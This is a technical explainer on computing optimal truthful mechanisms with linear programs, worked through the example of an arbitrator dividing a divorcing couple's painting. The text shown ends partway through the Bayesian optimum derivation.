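# Computing optimal mechanisms by linear programming: from two agents to many

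## What a mechanism is and what makes truthful reporting optimal

Mechanism design is the part of economics and game theory that deals with choosing the rules for a joint decision when the participants know their own preferences but the person setting the rules does not. It covers auctions, elections and procedures for dividing property. The subject began in 1960, when the economist Leonid Hurwicz described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), it found wide application only after 1972, when Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility, the requirement that nobody gains by lying. For the next three decades, researchers mostly found good rules by hand. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed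 having a computer find the best rule for each situation. They proved that linear programming can do this in polynomial time for any fixed number of participants if the rule may use chance, but that the problem is NP-complete even with two participants if it may not.

### A painting and an arbitrator

The chapter *Automated Mechanism Design* in Conitzer's 2006 doctoral thesis gives a small example. An arbitrator must decide what happens to a divorcing couple's painting. The arbitrator can give it to the husband, give it to the wife, hang it in a museum under the couple's joint ownership, or burn it. Nobody wants it burned, but that option is useful as a threat. Each spouse either cares little for the painting or is strongly attached to it, and the arbitrator cannot tell which. Even a spouse who cares little would rather have it than not.

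Suppose the arbitrator asks each spouse how much they care about the painting, gives it to whoever reports the stronger attachment, and picks the museum when the reports match. A husband who cares little then does better by overstating. If his wife reports "little", he gets the whole painting instead of a half share, and if she reports "a lot", he gets a half share instead of nothing. She has the same incentive, so both always report "a lot", the painting always goes to the museum, and the arbitrator learns nothing.

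The general setting has these parts:

- a finite set $O$ of outcomes (four, for the painting);
- agents $1,\dots,n$, the participants with private preferences;
- for each agent $i$ a finite set $\Theta_i$ of types, the preferences that agent may turn out to have (here "low" and "high");
- a prior $P$, which gives the probability of each type profile $\theta=(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)$, a list with one type per agent (the arbitrator thinks each spouse is "low" with probability 0.8);
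- a utility function $u_i(\theta_i,o)$, the worth of outcome $o$ to agent $i$ when its type is $\theta_i$;
- an objective whose expected value the designer wants to maximize.

Everyone knows all of this except the types, and each agent learns only its own. An agent's utility function is a table that everyone can read, and its type picks out one column. A type covers only the agent's own preferences, so the setting excludes, for example, a bidder who privately knows that the painting for sale is a forgery.

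A benevolent arbitrator would maximize social welfare, the sum of the agents' utilities, while one who runs arbitration as a business would maximize revenue, the sum of the agents' payments.

A mechanism is a function of the reported type profile. A deterministic mechanism assigns a single outcome to each profile. A randomized mechanism assigns a probability $x(\theta,o)$ to every outcome $o$, with the probabilities for each profile summing to 1. If payments are allowed, the mechanism also sets a payment $\pi_i(\theta)$ from each agent $i$, whose utility is usually assumed to be its value for the outcome minus what it pays. Conitzer and Sandholm's 2002 results concern settings without payments.

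### Why the designer need only consider truthful mechanisms

The setup so far doesn't require the arbitrator to ask the couple for their types. The couple could instead bid, or haggle over several rounds, and there is no obvious limit to the possible games. A game in which people bluff might produce a better outcome than any game in which they tell the truth.

By the revelation principle, a mechanism in which agents have no reason to lie can produce the same outcomes as any mechanism in which they bluff. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates the principle to 1973–1979; the philosopher Allan Gibbard gave the first version, and Roger Myerson and several other economists extended it. Conitzer and Sandholm explain it with an "interface layer", software that sits between the agents and any mechanism. Each agent tells the software its type. The software works out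 what an agent of that type would have done in the original mechanism, including any bluffing, and does it on the agent's behalf. The original mechanism receives the same messages, so it produces the same outcomes. An agent now has no reason to lie, because a lie would only make the software act on somebody else's preferences.

We can check this on an auction from *Mechanism Design*, another chapter of the same thesis. Two bidders compete for one item. Each values it at 2 or 2.5 with equal probability and may bid only 1 or 2. The higher bidder wins and pays their bid, and a coin toss settles ties. In one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone, each bidder bids 1 if their value is 2 and bids 2 if it is 2.5. With the software in front of this auction, bidders report their values and the software places those bids for them.

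A bidder with value 2 who reports truthfully expects 0.25, because half the time the rival also bids 1, and the coin toss is then worth 0.5. If it reported 2.5, it would gain nothing, because it would pay 2 for something it values at 2. A bidder with value 2.5 expects $\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.25)=0.375$ from the truth and $\tfrac12(0.75)+\tfrac12(0)=0.375$ from reporting 2. These are equal, so it gains nothing by lying either. The general proof uses the same comparison. If an agent gained from a false report, it would also have gained in the original game by acting as the type it reported does, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

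So the best truthful mechanism is as good as the best mechanism of any kind. The designer also no longer has to predict behaviour. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) notes that the equilibrium, in which everyone reports truthfully, is known beforehand, so the designer only has to optimize under constraints that keep truthful reporting an equilibrium.

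The principle preserves only one equilibrium, which the designer chooses. The auction above has two others, one where both bidders always bid 1 and one where both always bid 2, and in each the item goes to a random bidder regardless of the values. If agents randomize in the original equilibrium, the truthful copy may have to randomize too. The truthful copy also may not be simple, fast or even computable, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026).

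The revelation principle also assumes that agents have unlimited computing power, as Conitzer and Walsh (2016) point out in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. Some untruthful mechanisms do at least as well as any truthful one, and strictly better when agents cannot work out their best lie. This seems a minor worry when each agent has only a handful of types, and so only a few reports to compare. The principle can also fail when the facts limit what an agent can report, which *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) calls partial verification. In the painting case either spouse can claim anything, so the principle holds.

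### Truthfulness and participation in formulas

Write $\theta_{-i}$ for the types of everyone except agent $i$. Let

$$U_i(\hat\theta\,;\theta_i)=\sum_{o\in O}x(\hat\theta,o)\,u_i(\theta_i,o)-\pi_i(\hat\theta)$$

be what agent $i$ expects when its true type is $\theta_i$ and the reports are $\hat\theta$. The payment term drops out where there are no payments.

Dominant-strategy truthfulness (DSIC, for dominant-strategy incentive compatibility) requires, for every agent $i$, every true type $\theta_i$, every alternative report $\hat\theta_i$ and every $\theta_{-i}$,

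$$U_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}\,;\theta_i)\;\ge\;U_i(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i}\,;\theta_i).$$

Truth is then the best report even for an agent who has already seen everyone else's. The agent needs no prior and need not assume that the others are truthful or rational. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knew the rival bids could only choose between winning at the highest of them and losing, and bidding their true value always gets them the better outcome.

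Bayesian truthfulness (BIC) asks for the same inequality on average:

$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}}P(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,U_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}\,;\theta_i)\;\ge\;\sum_{\theta_{-i}}P(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,U_i(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i}\,;\theta_i).$$

Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) makes the strong assumptions that each agent knows its own type, has the correct prior over the others' types and expects them to report truthfully. A first-price auction in which software converts reported values into equilibrium bids is BIC but not dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC). A bidder with value 2.5 who learned that the rival had reported 2 would also report 2, and gain 0.75 instead of the 0.5 from reporting truthfully.

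Any DSIC mechanism is also BIC, since an inequality that holds in every case holds on average. The best BIC mechanism therefore does at least as well on the objective as the best DSIC one, though BIC is a less robust guarantee. The revelation principle yields a DSIC mechanism when the original game has an equilibrium in dominant strategies, but guarantees only BIC when the equilibrium is Bayesian.

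Participation needs its own constraint, because otherwise a designer after revenue could charge without limit. Sandholm, in *Automated Mechanism Design* (2003), a separate overview with the same title as the thesis chapter, supposes a fallback outcome for an agent who stays away and sets its utility to zero for every type. Adding a constant to a type's utilities changes no decision, so this costs no generality. Individual rationality (IR) then comes in two strengths. Ex post IR requires $U_i(\theta\,;\theta_i)\ge 0$ for every type profile $\theta$, so that an agent who knew everybody's type would still take part. Ex interim IR requires only

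$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}}P(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\,U_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}\,;\theta_i)\;\ge\;0,$$

which covers an agent who knows its own type and nothing more.

Adding an entry fee of 0.2 to the first-price auction illustrates the difference between ex interim and ex post IR. The fee does not depend on the report, so it does not change the incentives. A bidder with value 2 now has an expected utility of 0.05 and still joins, which satisfies ex interim IR. But when its rival has value 2.5, the bidder loses and still pays the 0.2 fee, which violates ex post IR. Even ex post IR averages over the mechanism's own randomization, so an agent may willingly take part in a randomized mechanism and still end up worse off than if it had stayed out.

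With a single agent, there are no other agents' types to be uncertain about, so the two notions of truthfulness are the same, and so are the two notions of participation.

### Designing for one instance

Most of the classical theory looks for one mechanism that works across a class of situations. The best-known example is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to general decisions and always picks the outcome with the highest total value. It needs no prior, but it requires payments, maximizes only welfare, and assumes that an agent's value for an outcome does not depend on money. Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction handles only a single item.

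Conitzer and Sandholm instead took one concrete setting as input, with its list of types and its prior, and computed the best mechanism for that setting. They called the approach automated mechanism design. The designer has to solve a new problem for each setting and trust the prior, but can use whatever is known about the particular agents. Sandholm's example is a large company that computes its procurement rules from statistics on its suppliers. Solved instances can also suggest theorems, a use Conitzer and Sandholm had proposed in 2002. In *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design* (2025), a deep-learning algorithm found candidate mechanisms for small problems, and a proof then established the general version.

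Working on one instance also changes what the field's best-known negative result implies. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1975) independently showed that if a deterministic rule chooses among three or more alternatives and preferences are unrestricted, then one fixed voter always gets their favourite, some alternative can never win, or some voter can sometimes gain by lying. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that randomizing does not remove the difficulty, because any strategy-proof (DSIC) randomized rule is a lottery over rules in which only one voter counts and rules in which only two alternatives can win.

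Both theorems depend on the assumption that preferences are unrestricted. Four outcomes have 24 strict rankings. If each of two agents may hold any of them, DSIC imposes $2\times24\times23\times24=26{,}496$ comparisons between telling the truth and lying. The couple have two types each, so DSIC imposes only eight. A rule that would violate DSIC if an agent had some other ranking is still acceptable if nobody can have that ranking.

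Single-peaked preferences are the classic exception of this kind. The alternatives lie along a line, like tax rates, and each voter likes them less as they get further from the voter's favourite in either direction. Choosing the median favourite is then strategy-proof. A voter below the median can move it only by claiming a favourite above it, which moves the result further from the voter's true favourite.

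Even with few types, dictatorship can be unavoidable. *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (2025) discusses the "circular domain", a restricted set of rankings on which every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity is still a dictatorship. Similarly, without payments or lotteries, the best DSIC mechanism for the painting gives it to the same spouse every time.

How decisive a strategy-proof rule can be depends on which preferences voters may have. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, studied a rule that elects an alternative when all but $k$ voters rank it first and otherwise elects the first choice of a randomly chosen voter. Under this rule, nobody gains by lying if every voter's utility gap between first and second choice is at least $k$ times the gap between second and last. Lederer also proved that when voters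 are nearly indifferent between their top two choices, no strategy-proof rule that meets a basic efficiency condition can be much more decisive than picking a voter at random.

### Linear programs and hard problems

A linear program maximizes a linear expression subject to linear equalities and inequalities. One example is to maximize $3x+2y$ subject to $2x+2y\le3$, with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. The permitted points form a polygon, and a best point always lies at one of its corners. Here that corner is $x=1$, $y=\tfrac12$, with value 4. Programs with more variables have the same geometry in more dimensions.

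If $x$ and $y$ must each be 0 or 1, the best value falls to 3, and in general checking the corners no longer finds the best solution. Trying every combination works for two variables, but a hundred variables have about $10^{30}$ combinations. A randomized mechanism may use any probabilities from 0 to 1, while a deterministic one may use only 0 and 1.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. Here the input is the full list of types, outcomes, utilities and probabilities, written out in digits. Conitzer and Sandholm allow only rational numbers, because a real number with endless digits could hold unlimited information in one entry.

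NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a proof of a "yes" answer can be checked in polynomial time. With two agents, the question "Is there a truthful deterministic mechanism with expected welfare of at least $G$?" is in NP. The proof is a table with one outcome for each pair of types, which can be checked by testing each incentive constraint and adding up the welfare. When the number of agents is unbounded, the table grows exponentially with the number of agents, so this argument no longer shows that the question is in NP.

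A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of them. Nobody has found one or proved that none exists, and most researchers expect that none does. By contrast, Conitzer (2026) explains in *Open problem* that a linear program can find an optimal mechanism in polynomial time for explicitly listed settings with a fixed number of agents, if the probabilities don't all have to be 0 or 1.

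Problems with many agents also involve #P, the class of counting problems whose answer is the number of solutions to an NP problem. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. A mechanism for many agents may be too large to write down, so *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (2026) defines hardness in terms of a procedure that takes one profile of reports and returns the allocation probabilities and payments for that profile. If even such a procedure would let one solve every problem in #P, then the problem is hard however the mechanism is described.

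## The two-agent problem written as a linear program

With two agents, a randomized mechanism is a table with a row for each type of agent 1 and a column for each type of agent 2. Each cell gives the probability of each outcome. In 2002 Conitzer and Sandholm treated these probabilities as unknowns and wrote the search for the best table as a linear program. Theorem 3 of their paper covers dominant-strategy truthfulness, and Theorem 4 covers Bayesian truthfulness.

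### The variables, the constraints and the objective

The index $i$ runs over the types of agent 1, $j$ over the types of agent 2, and $k$ over the outcomes. The variable $p(i,j,k)$ is the probability that the mechanism picks outcome $k$ when the agents report types $i$ and $j$. The designer knows the utilities $u_1(i,k)$ and $u_2(j,k)$ and the prior probabilities $P_1(i)$ and $P_2(j)$. For now, the two agents' types are independent.

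The numbers in each cell must form a lottery:

$$p(i,j,k)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_k p(i,j,k)=1 .$$

Conitzer and Sandholm's proof leaves these two conditions implicit, though Conitzer writes out the second in *Open problem*. The program needs them. Multiplying every entry in a table by ten doesn't affect whether it satisfies the incentive constraints, but it multiplies the objective value by ten. Without the sum-to-one condition, a program with any positive objective value would therefore have no maximum.

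Next come the incentive constraints. For dominant-strategy truthfulness (DSIC), agent 1 must not gain by reporting $l$ when its type is $i$, whatever agent 2 reports:

$$\sum_k p(i,j,k)\,u_1(i,k)\;\ge\;\sum_k p(l,j,k)\,u_1(i,k)\qquad\text{for all } i,\ l\ne i,\ j.$$

Both sides use the utilities of the true type $i$, because a lie moves the agent to another row of the table without changing its preferences. For agent 2 the roles swap, and a lie moves it to another column:

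$$\sum_k p(i,j,k)\,u_2(j,k)\;\ge\;\sum_k p(i,l,k)\,u_2(j,k)\qquad\text{for all } i,\ j,\ l\ne j.$$

One constraint from the painting case shows what these look like with numbers in them. In Conitzer's thesis, a husband who cares little for the painting values getting it at 2, joint ownership at 1, his wife's getting it at 0 and its burning at −10. Suppose the wife has reported "low". Let $h$, $m$ and $b$ be the probabilities of husband, museum and burning if he tells the truth, and $h'$, $m'$ and $b'$ the same probabilities if he claims "high". He has no reason to lie if

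$$2h+m-10b\;\ge\;2h'+m'-10b'.$$

For Bayesian truthfulness (BIC), the agent averages over the other's types, so there is one inequality for each pair of a true type and a false one:

$$\sum_j P_2(j)\sum_k p(i,j,k)\,u_1(i,k)\;\ge\;\sum_j P_2(j)\sum_k p(l,j,k)\,u_1(i,k)\qquad\text{for all } i,\ l\ne i,$$

and likewise for agent 2, with $P_1$ in place of $P_2$.

Under either notion the designer maximizes

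$$\sum_{i,j,k}P_1(i)\,P_2(j)\,g(i,j,k)\,p(i,j,k),$$

where $g(i,j,k)$ is how good outcome $k$ is for the designer when the types are $i$ and $j$. For social welfare, $g(i,j,k)=u_1(i,k)+u_2(j,k)$. The theorems allow any $g$ that an algorithm can evaluate in polynomial time. The function itself need not be linear, because the designer works out its values beforehand and they enter the program as plain numbers. A designer who cares about the worse-off agent can set $g(i,j,k)$ to the smaller of the two utilities, for example. But the objective does have to be an average of such numbers. The variance of an agent's utility doesn't qualify, because it contains the square of an average.

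### Why no two unknowns are ever multiplied

Every term above is a single unknown probability times numbers that the designer already has. Two assumptions are responsible for this.

One is that agents tell the truth, which the revelation principle allows the designer to assume. Without it, the designer would also have to work out how the agents behave. If an agent 1 of type $i$ reported $l$ with probability $s_1(l\mid i)$, and agent 2 behaved similarly, the chance of outcome $k$ would be

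$$\sum_{l,m}s_1(l\mid i)\,s_2(m\mid j)\,p(l,m,k),$$

which multiplies three unknowns together. Requiring truthful reports sets $s_1(i\mid i)=1$ and $s_2(j\mid j)=1$ in advance, and only $p$ remains.

The other is that agents maximize expected utility, so a lottery is worth the sum of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, notes that this is equivalent to preferences being "linear in the probabilities". As a result, if two tables satisfy all the constraints, any average of them does too. The permitted tables form a solid with flat faces, the many-dimensional version of the polygon in the earlier two-variable example.

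Real people often depart from expected utility. In cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, a person weights each outcome by a nonlinear function of the probabilities. Applying such a function to the unknowns $p(i,j,k)$ would make the constraints nonlinear. The program also relies on the revelation principle, and *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (Phade and Anantharam, 2021) shows that this principle fails for such agents. It gives a two-player example in which an untruthful mechanism achieves something that no direct truthful one can. Phade and Anantharam recover a version of the principle by having the operator first send each player a private random message and letting the outcome depend on both the messages and the reports. The designer then has to choose the messages too, which the program above does not cover.

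### How large the program is

Suppose each agent has ten types and there are five outcomes. The linear program has $10\times10\times5=500$ variables and 100 sum-to-one equations, one for each pair of types. DSIC requires an inequality for each combination of an agent's ten true types, nine false types and the other agent's ten possible reports, which gives 900 per agent and 1,800 in all. BIC requires 90 per agent and 180 in all. Conitzer and Sandholm's formulas give 2,000 and 200 because they also count the trivial comparison of each type with itself.

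The Bayesian program has a tenth as many incentive constraints as the DSIC program, but it isn't ten times easier, because each constraint involves 100 variables instead of 10. Both programs therefore have up to 18,000 coefficients in their incentive constraints.

The program always has an optimal solution. A mechanism that always picks the same outcome satisfies every constraint so far, since lying cannot change the outcome. The objective is bounded because all the variables lie between 0 and 1.

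For social welfare, the input is 120 numbers: two utility tables of 50 entries each and 20 prior probabilities. Doubling both the number of types per agent and the number of outcomes multiplies the number of variables by eight, which is polynomial growth. The coefficients are products of a few input numbers, so they don't get much longer. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that an algorithm can solve any linear program in time polynomial in its length. This gives the two theorems, which state that for either notion of truthfulness, a computer can find the best randomized mechanism for two agents in polynomial time.

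Conitzer and Sandholm used two agents only to simplify the exposition, and their theorems hold for any constant number of agents. The number must be constant because each additional agent adds another index to $p$ and so multiplies the number of variables.

### Payments, participation and correlated types

Conitzer's thesis extends the program in Theorem 41. With a constant number of agents, linear programming finds the best randomized mechanism in polynomial time, with or without payments, for DSIC or BIC, and for ex post or ex interim individual rationality (IR). This holds even if the agents' types are correlated.

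Payments add the variables $\pi_1(i,j)$ and $\pi_2(i,j)$, the amounts that the agents pay when the reports are $i$ and $j$. In the running example this makes 200 new variables. The DSIC constraint for agent 1 gains the term $-\pi_1(i,j)$ on the left side and $-\pi_1(l,j)$ on the right. Neither is multiplied by another variable, so the constraint is still linear. A designer who wants revenue adds $\pi_1(i,j)+\pi_2(i,j)$, weighted by the prior, to the objective. One who wants welfare net of payments subtracts the same sum. Further conditions on money are often linear too. In Conitzer's open problem, for example, no money may enter or leave the group, which adds one equation per cell requiring the payments to sum to zero.

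Each cell has one payment per agent, which is the same whichever outcome the lottery picks. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Self-interested Automated Mechanism Design and Implications for Optimal Combinatorial Auctions*, point out that this loses no generality if the agents and the designer are risk neutral about money, because then only the average payment matters.

People usually think of a payment as a price, due only if a sale happens, and prices do bring back products of unknowns. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example with one seller and one buyer. The object is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 100 or 20 to the buyer, with equal probability. A seller at 0 or a buyer at 100 is "weak", meaning eager to trade, and the other types are "strong". Myerson considers plans in which two weak traders always trade, at a price of 50, and two strong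 ones never do. A weak and a strong trader trade with probability $q$, and the weak one then makes a profit of $y$. A weak trader who pretends to be strong trades only with weak partners, with probability $q$ and a profit of $100-y$. Honesty therefore requires

$$\tfrac12 qy+\tfrac12(50)\;\ge\;\tfrac12 q(100-y),$$

which contains the product $qy$.

We can make the problem linear by treating the product $t=qy$, the weak trader's expected profit from meeting a strong one, as a variable. The constraint becomes $50q\le 25+t$. A strong trader takes part only if $y\le20$, which becomes $t\le20q$. Together, these two linear constraints give $50q\le25+20q$, so the highest possible probability of trade is $q=\tfrac56$, with $t=\tfrac{50}{3}$. Dividing $t$ by $q$ recovers the profit, $y=20$, which is Myerson's answer.

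Researchers still use this device. In *Auction Design with Private Priors and Costly Learning* (2026), the seller decides by lottery which costly "experiment" the bidders run to learn their values. The allocation and the payment both depend on the experiment, so the linear program uses the product of each with the experiment's probability as a variable. Its optimal value is the highest revenue any mechanism in the class studied can reach.

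Both kinds of IR are also linear. Ex post IR adds one inequality per cell for each agent, 200 in the example, while ex interim IR adds only 20, one for each type of each agent. The fallback outcome with no payments satisfies all of them, so the program still has a solution when they are added.

When types are correlated, the prior is a joint table $P(i,j)$ with 100 entries, and $P(i,j)$ replaces $P_1(i)P_2(j)$ in the objective. The DSIC constraints don't change because they don't contain the prior. In the Bayesian constraints, agent 1 weights the cells by $P(j\mid i)$ instead of $P_2(j)$. The weights on the lying side are also $P(j\mid i)$ rather than $P(j\mid l)$, since lying about its type doesn't change what an agent believes. Suppose the couple's feelings about the painting are linked, so that both spouses are "low" with probability 0.7, both are "high" with probability 0.1, and each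 mixed case has probability 0.1. Each spouse is still "low" with probability 0.8 overall, but a "low" spouse thinks the other is "low" with probability 0.875, while a "high" spouse thinks so with probability 0.5. Correlation changes only the program's coefficients, so the program is no harder to solve.

### Drawing the outcome

Once the designer has the solution, the agents report, and the designer looks up the cell for their reports and draws an outcome at random with the probabilities in that cell. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the designer can draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and choose the first outcome if the number is below 0.5, the second if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the third otherwise.

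It is best to draw the outcome with the exact probabilities. Some incentive constraints usually hold with equality at the optimum, so a small rounding error can make a lie slightly profitable. Exact drawing is possible because some optimal mechanism is always a corner of the permitted region, and corners have rational coordinates when the input is rational. *The Fast Loaded Dice Roller* (Saad, Freer and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that draws exactly from a list of rational probabilities by flipping fair coins. On average, it needs at most six more flips than the theoretical minimum.

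The agents may also worry that the designer cheats on the draw. Conitzer notes that randomized mechanisms would be unacceptable in many real applications. Publishing the probabilities removes part of the objection. Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation*, distinguish mechanisms that output only one random result from those that output the whole distribution. If a mechanism outputs the whole distribution, each agent can recompute it from the reports and check its own expected share, and the agents can make the draw together. The linear program's solution gives the whole distribution, since every cell lists all its probabilities.

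### Agents who dislike risk

A mechanism is truthful in expectation if telling the truth maximizes each agent's expected utility over the mechanism's random draw, whatever the others report. The DSIC inequalities in the program impose exactly this condition. An agent who knew the outcome of the draw in advance might still want to lie.

Suppose telling the truth gives an agent an even chance of a prize worth 100 in money, and lying gives it something worth 45 for certain. In the program, telling the truth is worth 50, so the constraint holds. But if the agent is risk averse and its utility is the square root of money, telling the truth is worth $\tfrac12\sqrt{100}=5$ and lying is worth about 6.7, so it lies.

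Without payments, the designer can correct this mistake by entering 10 and 6.7 in the utility table in place of 100 and 45, since the table can hold any numbers. If the designer doesn't know how much risk an agent will bear, the agent can have several types that differ only in their tolerance for risk. With payments, changing the table isn't enough, because subtracting a payment from a value already assumes that the agent is neutral to risk in money. Conitzer and Sandholm called the standard assumption about payments "quite unrealistic", partly for this reason, and listed it among the drawbacks of the classical mechanisms.

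But Dughmi and Peres (2012), in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, proved that the designer can turn any mechanism that is truthful in expectation into one that is truthful for risk-averse agents, with the same allocation probabilities and the same average payments. The new payment depends on the draw. If $v$ is the agent's reported value for the outcome that comes up, and $E$ is the agent's expected value minus its expected payment, the agent pays $v-E$. In the example above, $E$ is 50, so the agent pays 50 if it wins the prize, receives 50 if it doesn't, and ends up with 50 either way.

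An honest agent gets $E$ for certain. A liar's expected payoff is the same as in the original mechanism, where it was at most $E$, and any remaining risk can only make lying worse for a risk-averse agent. So the designer doesn't need to know how risk averse the agents are.

Dughmi and Peres also discuss the limits. The seller may have to pay a buyer, which can be unnatural. The designer takes on the risk that the agents shed, so it must be risk neutral. The method also requires computing $E$, which is hard for some mechanisms in the literature, though here it is a sum over one cell. Finally, an allocation rule chosen on the assumption that agents are risk neutral may no longer be the best one.

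A stricter requirement is universal truthfulness, which means that the mechanism is a random draw among deterministic truthful mechanisms. An agent has no reason to lie even if it knows the draw in advance, so the mechanism is truthful whatever the agent's attitude to risk. *Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents* (2013) points out that such a mechanism is not necessarily a good one for risk-averse agents. Researchers usually measure it against the best result for risk-neutral agents, and the best result for risk-averse agents is different.

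Universal truthfulness also limits how fairly a mechanism can divide goods. Babaioff and colleagues study the division of $m$ indivisible goods between two agents and measure fairness by the maximin share, the most an agent could secure by splitting the goods into two bundles and getting the worse one. Earlier researchers had shown that a deterministic truthful mechanism that allocates all the goods cannot guarantee both agents more than a fraction of order $1/m$ of this share, and the same limit applies to universally truthful mechanisms. Babaioff and colleagues give a mechanism that is truthful only in expectation and guarantees each agent two thirds of the share in every draw.

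Requiring universal truthfulness would also remove the benefit of randomizing in the designer's problem. The expected objective of a draw among deterministic mechanisms is an average of their objectives, so it can't be higher than that of the best of them. A designer who requires universal truthfulness can therefore do just as well with the best deterministic mechanism, but finding that mechanism is the NP-complete problem.

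An intermediate requirement applies when the designer knows only how each type ranks the outcomes. *Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences* (2013) describes notions of truthfulness based on stochastic dominance. In the stronger of the two common versions, telling the truth must give the agent at least as high a chance of getting its favourite outcome as any lie does, at least as high a chance of getting one of its top two, and so on down the ranking. Telling the truth is then best for every utility function that fits the ranking. These conditions compare sums of probabilities, so they fit into the same linear program. With five outcomes, each of the 1,800 inequalities in the running example is replaced by four, for a total of 7,200.

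## Two examples solved by hand: a painting and a bridge

Conitzer and Sandholm wrote software that solves each instance of the linear program with CPLEX, a commercial optimization package. Their 2003 paper on its first results, *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design*, covers the divorcing couple's painting and several problems of paying for public goods, including a bridge. The painting and bridge examples have two agents with two types each, so we can solve them by hand and see where the solver's odd-looking probabilities come from.

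### The painting: five answers

As before, each spouse is "low" with probability 0.8, independently of the other. The utilities are the same for both:

| Outcome | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the painting | 2 | 100 |
| Joint ownership, museum | 1 | 50 |
| The other spouse gets it | 0 | 0 |
| The painting burns | −10 | −10 |

The arbitrator wants the highest expected sum of utilities and, for now, cannot use payments. An arbitrator who knew the types would never burn anything. The couple would get 2 between them when both are low (probability 0.64) and 100 otherwise, so the expected welfare would be $0.64\times2+0.36\times100=37.28$. No mechanism can beat that. The best that truthful mechanisms can do depends on the kind of truthfulness and on whether the arbitrator may randomize:

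| Mechanism | Best expected welfare |
|---|---|
| Types known to the arbitrator | 37.28 |
| Randomized, BIC | 35.10 |
| Randomized, DSIC | 33.28 |
| Deterministic, BIC | 32.48 |
| Deterministic, DSIC | 21.60 |

Conitzer and Sandholm's solver found both deterministic mechanisms. The DSIC mechanism always gives the painting to the same spouse, which yields $0.8\times2+0.2\times100=21.6$. The BIC mechanism sends the painting to the museum when both spouses report low, gives it to a spouse who alone reports high, and burns it when both report high. A low spouse who claims to be high then gets 2 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, an average of −0.4, whereas honesty yields 0.8. Burning the painting lowers expected welfare only a little because both spouses are high only 4% of the time.

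### Reducing the program to three unknowns

With four pairs of types and four outcomes, the randomized program has 16 probabilities. Most of them can go.

Either type values joint ownership exactly half as much as sole ownership, the same as a fair coin toss for the painting, so a randomized mechanism doesn't need that option. The spouses also have identical utilities and priors, so swapping the roles of husband and wife in any truthful mechanism gives another truthful mechanism with the same welfare. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two gives a mechanism that treats the spouses alike, is still truthful and has the same welfare, so it is enough to search among symmetric mechanisms.

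Burning the painting when both report low would only make honesty less attractive to the low type, so a coin toss decides that case. Three unknowns remain:

- $x$, the chance that a spouse who alone reports high gets the painting;
- $z$, the chance that it burns in that case (otherwise the low spouse gets it);
- $b$, the chance that it burns when both report high (otherwise they toss a coin).

Expected welfare is then

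$$W=5.92+31.36x-7.04z-4.8b .$$

The arbitrator has to worry about low spouses who claim to be high. Against a low partner, honesty is worth 1 (the coin toss) and the lie is worth $2x-10z$. Against a high partner, honesty is worth $2(1-x-z)-10z$ and the lie $1-11b$. So honesty is at least as good in the two situations if

$$2x-10z\le1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2x+12z-11b\le1 .$$

DSIC requires both inequalities. BIC requires only their average, with weights 0.8 and 0.2:

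$$2x-5.6z-2.2b\le1 .$$

In both programs $x+z\le1$. We first solve each program without the constraints on high spouses. Dropping these constraints cannot lower the maximum, so if the solution satisfies them, it also solves the full problem.

### Why the arbitrator needs a fire

Without burning, $z=b=0$ and all three inequalities reduce to $2x\le1$. When only one spouse is high, that spouse gets the painting just half the time, and welfare is 21.6, no better than always giving it to the husband. Neither lotteries nor relaxing DSIC to BIC helps.

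This is because a high spouse's utilities over the other three outcomes are exactly 50 times a low spouse's. Multiplying utilities by 50 doesn't change which lottery a spouse prefers. Both types would therefore make whichever report brings the larger expected share of the painting, and the arbitrator could not tell them apart.

Low and high spouses differ in how much risk of fire they will accept to get the painting. A fire costs either spouse 10, which is five times the painting's value to a low spouse and a tenth of its value to a high one. If the alternative is getting nothing, a low spouse accepts a risk of up to 1/6 that the painting burns, and a high spouse accepts up to 10/11. By attaching a risk of fire to the report "high", the arbitrator ensures that only a high spouse wants to make it.

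### The Bayesian optimum

Suppose a lone high spouse always gets the painting, so $x=1$ and $z=0$. An honest low spouse expects 0.8. One who lies expects

$$0.8\times2+0.2\,[(1-b)-10b]=1.8-2.2b .$$

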